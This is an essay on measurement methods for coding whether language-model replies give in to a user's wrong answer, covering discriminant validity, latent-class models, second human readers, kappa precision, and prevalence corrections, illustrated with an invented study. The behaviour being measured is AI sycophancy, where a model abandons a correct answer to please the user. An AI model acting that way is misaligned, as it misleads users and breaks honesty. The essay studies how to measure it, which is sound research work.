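In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that validating a measure of a trait requires both convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with another measure of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that it agrees less well with measures of other traits. An anxiety questionnaire that matches an anxiety interview isn't much use if it matches a depression interview just as closely.

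The coder's kappa of 0.46 with the regex is convergent evidence. A discriminant check needs a second category that the measures might be detecting by mistake, and apology is the obvious candidate. The researcher labels all 200 replies for whether they apologise, in a separate pass without looking at the labels for giving in. This should be fairly quick and reliable, since Alnasser and colleagues' two human coders agreed closely on apology. The researcher then compares the regex with both sets of labels. If the regex agrees better with the apology labels than with the labels for giving in, it is mainly a check on apology, and its agreement with the coder is poor evidence about giving in.

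Apologising and giving in often go together, so some overlap is expected. The comparison is therefore relative, and Campbell and Fiske set out all the correlations in a table with at least two traits and two methods. In the invented study, the second regex could look for the user's wrong answer in the reply's conclusion, and it should agree with the "gives in" label better than the apology regex does. If the two regexes agree with each other more than either agrees with the coder's label for its own category, something about the method is creating agreement, for instance because long replies give any pattern more chances to match.

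The categories most worth testing are the ones closest in meaning. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* reports that semantic similarity was one of the main difficulties LLMs had in applying a codebook. Giving in is easy to distinguish from a cheerful offer of further help, so the researcher needs to know whether the check can also distinguish it from apologising, conceding a minor point or restating the user's view.

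A discriminant check only covers the confusions someone thought to test for. If something other than apology, such as the length of a reply, had misled the coder, this comparison would have missed it.

### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Latent-class models treat the true label as an unobserved variable and estimate how accurate each source is from the pattern of agreement alone. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* traces the approach back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979.

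Let p be the share of replies that give in. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of those replies that the coder and the regex mark, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of the other replies that they mark by mistake. If their errors are independent given the truth, then

share marked by both = p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

Each of the other three cells has a similar equation. The four shares in a two-by-two table add up to 100 percent, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns, so many answers fit equally well. Adding a third source gives seven independent shares and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

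The model also needs an assumption about which of its two groups is "gives in", because swapping the groups fits the data equally well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated judgements by one LLM, assumes that the LLM accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The smallest LLM it tested met this weak requirement by accepting about 88 percent of correct answers and 79 percent of wrong ones. A majority vote over that LLM's repeated judgements would still accept most wrong answers. The paper also finds that the size of the gap between the two acceptance rates affects how well the method recovers the truth.

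A dependent source does more damage than a weak one. Suppose that the invented researcher somehow knew that 30 replies give in, and that the coder had marked 27 of them and 13 of the other 170. Only the regex's two rates would then be unknown. Under independence, its 24 matches among the coder's marks and its 44 matches overall give

27 × s₂ + 13 × f₂ = 24

30 × s₂ + 170 × f₂ = 44

The solution is s₂ = 0.84 and f₂ = 0.11, but the regex actually finds 37 percent of the replies that give in and wrongly matches 19 percent of the others. Although the equations fit the observed table perfectly, they have no term for a shared error, so they attribute all the agreement to the truth. If three sources all respond to apologies, fitting the model could produce a "gives in" group made up of apologetic replies, with excellent accuracy estimates for all three sources.

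When there are only two sources, comparing two models may provide enough data to estimate their error rates, provided that the coder and the regex each have the same error rates on both models. Separate tables for A and B then give six independent shares for six unknowns. The invented study does not meet this condition, because the coder wrongly marked 12 of A's 85 replies that held firm but only 1 of B's 85. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in LLM judges, whose error rates can depend on what they are reading, so a rate measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another.

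More elaborate ways of combining the votes do little to correct errors the models share. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on the panel of nine models. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* drops the independence assumption and gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. A simple version for the invented study would assume only that the coder got at least 90 percent of the labels right, which allows up to 20 errors. Each error can change the gap between A and B by one point, so the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in B's direction to 32 points in A's. This range includes the true gap of zero, and the agreement between the coder and the regex does not narrow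 it.

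## Adding an independent reader and correcting the estimate

A second person who reads the same replies can narrow that range. Unlike the regex, this reader applies the codebook, and they won't repeat the coder's 13 false marks unless they also treat apologies as surrender.

Suppose a second reader labels all 200 replies in the invented study without mistakes. This reader marks 15 of A's replies and 15 of B's, so the gap between A and B disappears. Yet the two readers agree on 92 percent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.72, which many papers would call "substantial" without checking further. Separate kappas of 0.61 for A and 0.88 for B give some warning of the problem, but comparing each reader's rates for A and B shows it most clearly, so the researcher should report those rates alongside kappa.

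### What the second reader should read

With 200 short replies, the second reader can read them all. A larger collection requires a sample, and the main part of it should be random, with the same number of replies from each model. Agreement and the second reader's rates on the random sample are estimates of those for the whole collection.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* illustrates how little a random sample can reveal about a rare behaviour. Language models labelled 17,930 turns of conversation between people and a career-reflection agent. In the larger of the paper's two studies, the agent challenged the user in 1.2 percent of its turns. At that rate, 100 random turns would contain about one challenge on average, and three in ten such samples would contain none. When two people coded 100 of the agent's turns, they disagreed on seven about whether the agent had challenged the user, and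 kappa was 0.34. The paper attributes the low kappa to the code's rarity, but seven disagreements are a lot for such a rare behaviour.

The researcher can add an enriched set, chosen to contain likely cases. In the invented study, it might include the coder's borderline replies and the replies that both the coder and the regex marked. The researcher should report agreement on this set in a separate table. The second reader should receive both sets shuffled together, so that they can't guess a reply's label from its position.

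The second reader shouldn't see the model names, the coder's labels, or any notes on how reliable each category has been. Parikh removed such notes after LLM coders in an early run avoided codes whose notes mentioned low agreement, and a human reader might do the same.

The second reader needs some practice before starting. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, two people coded the same 40 turns, compared their results and revised the codebook. They then independently coded 100 new turns by the agent and 100 by participants. During practice, however, people can reach understandings that never make it into the written codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, therefore skipped practice and discussion so that people and language models would have exactly the same instructions. A reasonable compromise is to practise on replies from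 outside the study, write every decision into the codebook and then freeze it.

The researcher should calculate agreement from the labels the two people first assigned. The two can then discuss their disagreements to settle the final labels, but agreement after that mostly reflects the discussion rather than their independent judgments.

### How many replies are enough

If the two readers agree on a share a of n random replies, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

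1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

This formula does not include the size of the whole collection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* had two people code only about 1 percent of its turns, and it correctly argues that precision depends on the number of turns coded, not their share of the total.

Kappa has a wider margin of error than percent agreement. The table assumes that each reader marks 20 percent of the replies and that kappa is 0.70, which corresponds to about 90 percent agreement.

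| Replies both people read | Replies the coder marked | Margin for agreement | Margin for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | ±8 points | ±0.26 |
| 100 | 20 | ±6 points | ±0.18 |
| 200 | 40 | ±4 points | ±0.13 |
| 400 | 80 | ±3 points | ±0.09 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many replies. A sample of 100 is enough to distinguish good coding from poor coding, but not a kappa of 0.65 from one of 0.75. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* reports human coders' kappas of 0.72 for restating what the user had said and 0.82 for closed questions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Separate figures for models A and B are even less precise because each uses half the sample.

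One exception is a sample that makes up a large share of a small collection. If the second reader labels 100 of the 200 invented replies and the researcher only wants to know how often the two people would agree on those 200, the margin falls from 6 points to about 4. It remains 6 if the researcher wants to generalise to other replies from the same models.

### Three readers and an adjudicator

To check the codebook, Parikh labelled 198 transcripts that had supplied no examples for it, on the basic question of whether the model held its position or gave in. Six LLM coders using the codebook matched these labels with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. With a simpler set of rules that Parikh had written earlier, the same coders reached only 0.68 to 0.81, so the codebook clearly helped. But because Parikh also wrote the codebook, this agreement shows only that it conveys Parikh's reading to a language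 model. Another person might still read the transcripts differently.

Parikh and two student assistants independently coded the same 50 transcripts to test the 17 codes for how a model kept or gave up its position. The students had the codebook, a one-page guide and about 45 minutes with Parikh on a worked example. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for the three people together and ranged from 0.40 to 0.52 for the three pairs. Alpha among the six LLM coders was 0.66 on the same transcripts.

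Some of the disagreement was concentrated in the 10 transcripts, out of 50, that came from Anthropic's models. The table shows how many of these 10 each reader marked for two of the codes.

| Code | Parikh | Student 1 | Student 2 | At least three of six LLM coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held its position and named the user's feeling | 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Held its position and warned the user | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

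Two of the study's main findings are that Anthropic's models name feelings and warn users more than other vendors' models do. If Parikh had been the only reader, the first-pass labels would have missed most of the evidence for both findings. Parikh wrote the definitions but applied them differently from everyone else, and a lone coder who writes the codebook has no way of noticing such a difference.

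Parikh then adjudicated all three sets of human labels wherever they differed from the LLM coders' labels, accepting 113 marks and rejecting 73 under one written set of rules. Alpha among the human labels rose from 0.46 to 0.79, but Parikh warns that the higher figure largely measures one person's consistency. Alpha compares the labels in three columns, one for each reader. After adjudication, the same person had settled the disputed entries in all three columns by the same rules, so those entries tended to match even if the rules were wrong. In the invented study, the coder and the accurate second reader disagree on 16 replies. If the coder settled all 16, agreement would rise to 100 percent and the false gap would remain.

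The adjudicated labels from Parikh's own pass also matched the LLM majority at 0.83. This agreement is also partly circular, because at least three of the six LLM coders had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks Parikh accepted.

One comparison avoids much of the problem, because the student involved started coding after Parikh had adjudicated this pass and never saw the LLM coders' marks. Parikh's kappa with that student rose from 0.33 to 0.83 for naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 for warnings. The rulings therefore moved Parikh's labels towards a reading that another person reached independently. This is good evidence for these two codes, and better than the 0.79 for all codes.

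The string counts tracked the coded rates of self-citation and empathy (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.71), but they can't settle a disagreement over what a code means. Of the 50 transcripts, the three people marked two, six and none as cases where the model held its position by citing itself or its rules. For this code, the string count supports the ranking of the models much better than it supports any particular rate.

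### A language model as the second reader

Researchers may want to use an LLM coder instead of a second person because it is cheap and can read the whole collection. Published kappas between LLM coders and people vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what the LLMs read and which human labels the researchers compared them with.

Watanabe, Kumoi and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format*, asked high school students how to improve three lessons presented as AI-generated dialogues. One person labelled the comments that 38 students wrote about the first lesson. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled them again in a separate session, without seeing the person's labels, and the kappa between the two sets was 0.952. With only about 40 labels, that kappa allows roughly two disagreements. The task was also easy, because a complaint that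 the speakers talk too fast uses almost the same words as the name of its category.

That kappa doesn't cover the comments on the other two lessons. The LLM labelled those comments using the coder's labels as examples, and the coder then corrected its output, so the two sets of labels were not independent.

The coder in *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) had a much harder task. The researchers built an agent that helps people think through major decisions, such as quitting a job. When the agent detected that a user was focusing on one side of a decision, it asked why. One researcher sorted the 232 answers into nine kinds of reason, and four language models running on the university's own computers then coded the same answers using the finished codebook. Their kappas with the researcher were between 0.42 and 0.50.

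To apply these categories, the reader has to infer what kind of reason a user is giving. In the codebook, a user's comment that people have to be practical to live on what they earn is an example of a reason that lies in the nature of the decision. Another user's comment that practicality matters when considering a pet's welfare is an example of deliberate prioritisation. A careful reader could easily swap these two labels.

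The best model, Mistral Small, agreed with the researcher on 119 of 199 answers. Of the 80 disagreements, 48 involve deliberate prioritisation. Only 9 are between answers that name an emotion and answers that analyse a personal tendency, although Tarvirdians and colleagues attribute the moderate kappas to the difficulty of separating these two categories. Of the 22 answers that the researcher attributed to the nature of the decision, the model put 12 under deliberate prioritisation. Without a second person's labels, we can't tell whether the model, the researcher or the definition is at fault.

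Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used several human readers in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A Gemini model applied 28 codes, such as whether a chatbot claimed to be sentient. To test the model, the researchers took ten messages it had flagged and ten random messages for each code, 560 in all. Three members of the team judged each message without seeing the model's labels. Fleiss' kappa among the human readers was 0.613, and Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.566.

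These two kappas are close, but they measure slightly different things. A majority of three people usually contains less random error than one person's labels, so it should be easier to match. The figures also combine all 28 codes, with only 20 messages for each. For two sensitive codes, team members checked every message that the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. More than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were therefore wrong, which the overall kappa didn't show. Checking only flagged messages also couldn't show how many cases the model had missed.

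| Study | Text that the LLM labelled | Human reference | LLM's kappa | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Comments from 38 students | One coder | 0.95 | not measured |
| Tarvirdians and colleagues | Reasons for a pattern of thinking | One coder | 0.42–0.50 | not measured |
| Moore and colleagues | 560 chat messages, half of them flagged by the LLM | Majority of three people | 0.57 | 0.61 |
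| *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* | Turns by a career-reflection agent | Turns on which two people agreed | 0.85–0.97 | 0.34–0.90 |

The kappas in the last row are inflated because *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* tested its LLM coders only on turns where the two people had given the same label. These were 86 to 96 percent of the turns, depending on the code, and they exclude the turns people found hardest. For restating what the user had said, the LLM's kappa was 0.97 and the people's was 0.72. Only the people's figure includes the disputed turns, so the difference isn't evidence that the LLM read the turns better than a person would.

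The models also differed in strength. Tarvirdians and colleagues chose small models that could run locally to protect the participants' privacy, and a larger model might have done better. Even so, a kappa of 0.95 on complaints about a lesson would be weak evidence of how well an LLM could judge whether a reply gives in. The researcher needs to test the LLM on similar replies, using labels from a person other than the coder.

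### Whether an LLM can stand in for a person

Nakamura and colleagues make the strongest case that a language model can serve as the independent reader. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models labelled the texts from the same codebooks. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers considerably less often.

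The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that divided the researchers. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. They argue that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or rules, and that researchers shouldn't assume the human label is right whenever a person and an LLM differ.

This is a fair objection to treating a lone coder as the gold standard. In the invented study, an LLM that rejected the coder's 12 false marks on A's replies would be right. But similar rates of agreement don't mean people and LLMs make the same kinds of mistake. An LLM could agree with people as often as people agree with one another and still make most of its errors on model A.

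The comparison also depends on how closely the human coders agree with each other. Parikh left out one person at a time and tested whether an LLM coder matched the remaining people better than the missing person did. Four of the six LLM coders passed with the original human labels, but none passed after adjudication had made those labels more alike. Nakamura and colleagues' three readers had no practice round, and none was an expert on all 14 subjects, so trained specialists might have set a higher standard. The researchers also wrote most of the codebooks themselves, with help from GPT-5.5, because few of the original studies had published theirs, but they got similar results on three studies that had detailed original codebooks.

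Another limit is that several LLMs may add much less than several people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same as another human did (25.8 percent). But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0 percent of points, compared with only 3.1 percent for pairs of human reviewers.

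The size of the difference may not carry over to coding, because reviewing a paper is much more open-ended than applying a codebook, and the AI reviewers all used the same software and could raise at most five points each. The direction of the difference fits Parikh's results, where the LLM coders agreed with one another more than the people did, and Kohli's finding that nine models were worth about two independent votes. One LLM coder can be a useful extra reader, but adding five more is no substitute for adding a person.

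Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among LLMs to choose which texts people should review. This finds ambiguous rules efficiently but misses errors that all the LLMs share, so the human reader should also get a random sample.

### Correcting the reported rate

Once a second reader has shown how often the coder goes wrong, the researcher can correct the coder's rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

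p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the true share of replies that give in, and q is the share that the coder marked as giving in. Se is the coder's sensitivity, the share marked among replies that give in. Sp is the coder's specificity, the share left unmarked among replies that don't.

The formula reverses the earlier calculation of the rate that a coder with given error rates would report (Se is the earlier s, and 1 − Sp is the earlier f). In the invented study, the coder marked 27 of the 30 replies that give in, so Se is 0.90. The coder left 157 of the other 170 unmarked, so Sp is 0.924. With q = 0.20,

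p = (0.20 + 0.924 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.924 − 1) = 0.124 / 0.824 = 0.15

The corrected rate is 15 percent, which is the true rate. But if the researcher applies the same Se and Sp to each model separately, the formula gives about 22 percent for A and 8 percent for B, and the false gap grows from 12 points to about 15. The formula assumes that the coder made the same kinds of error at the same rates on both models. Such errors would shrink a real gap, so the formula widens the observed gap to compensate, even though the coder's errors created the gap in this case.

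Estimating the error rates separately for each model removes it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's rate (q) | 26% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (Se) | 14/15 = 0.933 | 13/15 = 0.867 |
| Specificity (Sp) | 73/85 = 0.859 | 84/85 = 0.988 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 22% | 8% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 15% | 15% |

In a real study, the researcher would have to estimate these error rates from the second reader's sample, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the second reader labels 50 random replies from A and finds that about 42 hold firm. On average, the coder would have wrongly marked six of those 42. By chance, the number could easily be four or eight, and the corrected rate for A would then be 20 or 9 percent. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the coder's rate is lower than the estimated share of false marks, as it would be for B if the specificity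 estimate were 0.85.

The correction also needs a random or reweighted sample. It treats the second reader's labels as true, so if that reader also counted apologies as giving in, the coder's specificity would look high and the correction would leave the error in place.

### Combining many cheap labels with a random expert sample

A related approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The researcher gets cheap labels for every reply, for example from an LLM coder, and has an expert label a random sample. The difference between the two in the sample then corrects the rate for the whole collection:

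corrected rate = cheap rate in all replies + (expert's rate − cheap rate, both in the sample)

Suppose the invented study grows to 10,000 replies, and 15 percent still give in. An LLM coder marks 20 percent of the replies as giving in, with the same mix of errors as the invented coder. An expert reads 400 random replies and marks 60 of them (15 percent), while the LLM marks 80 of the same 400 (20 percent). The expert's rate is 5 points lower, so the corrected rate for the full study is 20 − 5 = 15 percent.

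The expert's sample alone would also have given 15 percent, but the LLM's labels help reduce some of the error due to chance in the sample. If the 400 replies happen to include unusually many that give in, the expert's count is too high, but the LLM's count in the sample is usually too high as well, so the difference between them changes less than either count does. This works only if the LLM's labels match the expert's closely enough, as the table shows.

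| Labels used | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM coder alone, 10,000 replies | 20% | ±0.8 points |
| Regex alone, 10,000 replies | 22% | ±0.8 points |
| Expert alone, 400 replies | 15% | ±3.5 points |
| Expert and LLM coder | 15% | ±2.8 points |
| Expert and regex | 15% | ±5.0 points |

The automated labels alone give a precise but biased estimate. Adding the LLM coder's labels to the expert's narrows the margin of error by about a fifth. Adding the regex labels widens it, because the regex is wrong on 26 percent of replies and its errors add noise to the difference. Some versions of the method reduce this problem by giving less weight to automated labels that predict the expert's labels poorly.

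Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues call their version of this approach prediction-powered inference. Naoki Egami and colleagues developed a version called design-based supervised learning, which uses the chance that each reply had of reaching the expert. If the expert read a reply, its corrected label is

cheap label + (expert's label − cheap label) / chance of selection

and if the expert didn't read it, the cheap label stays as it is. With 400 random replies out of 10,000, the chance of selection is 4 percent, so each correction counts 25 times. The corrected labels of single replies can look absurd (a false mark becomes −24), but their average is right over repeated samples.

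This version can also use an enriched sample if the researcher sets each reply's chance of selection in advance. The expert could read a random 15 percent of the replies that the LLM marked and 1.25 percent of the rest, which again makes about 400. A correction to a marked reply would then have a weight of about 7, and a correction to an unmarked one would have a weight of 80. If someone picked the enriched set by eye, the chances of selection are unknown, so the researcher can't include it in the estimate this way.

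To compare A and B, the researcher needs the expert to label a random sample of replies from each. Suppose the 10,000 replies are split evenly between the models and the LLM coder makes the same uneven errors as the invented coder. If the expert labels 200 replies from each model, the correction is −11 points for A and +1 for B, on average. This reduces the 12-point gap to zero, with a margin of about 5.5 points. With the expert's labels alone, the margin would be about 7 points. Either margin is small enough to show that the original gap is wrong.

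Parikh names both methods but has not applied them, so the study's published rates come directly from the LLM coders' labels. The 50 transcripts that people coded showed no sign that the LLM coders erred more on one vendor's models, but Parikh concedes that a sample this small can rule out only a large bias.

Both methods treat the expert's label as correct, but some replies may not have a single right label. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range, and they use disagreement among LLMs to estimate how many texts are open to more than one reading. A reply that says "You may well be right, though I still get 7" could be one of these texts. Reading more replies would make the corrected rate more precise, but it would not settle how to label this one.
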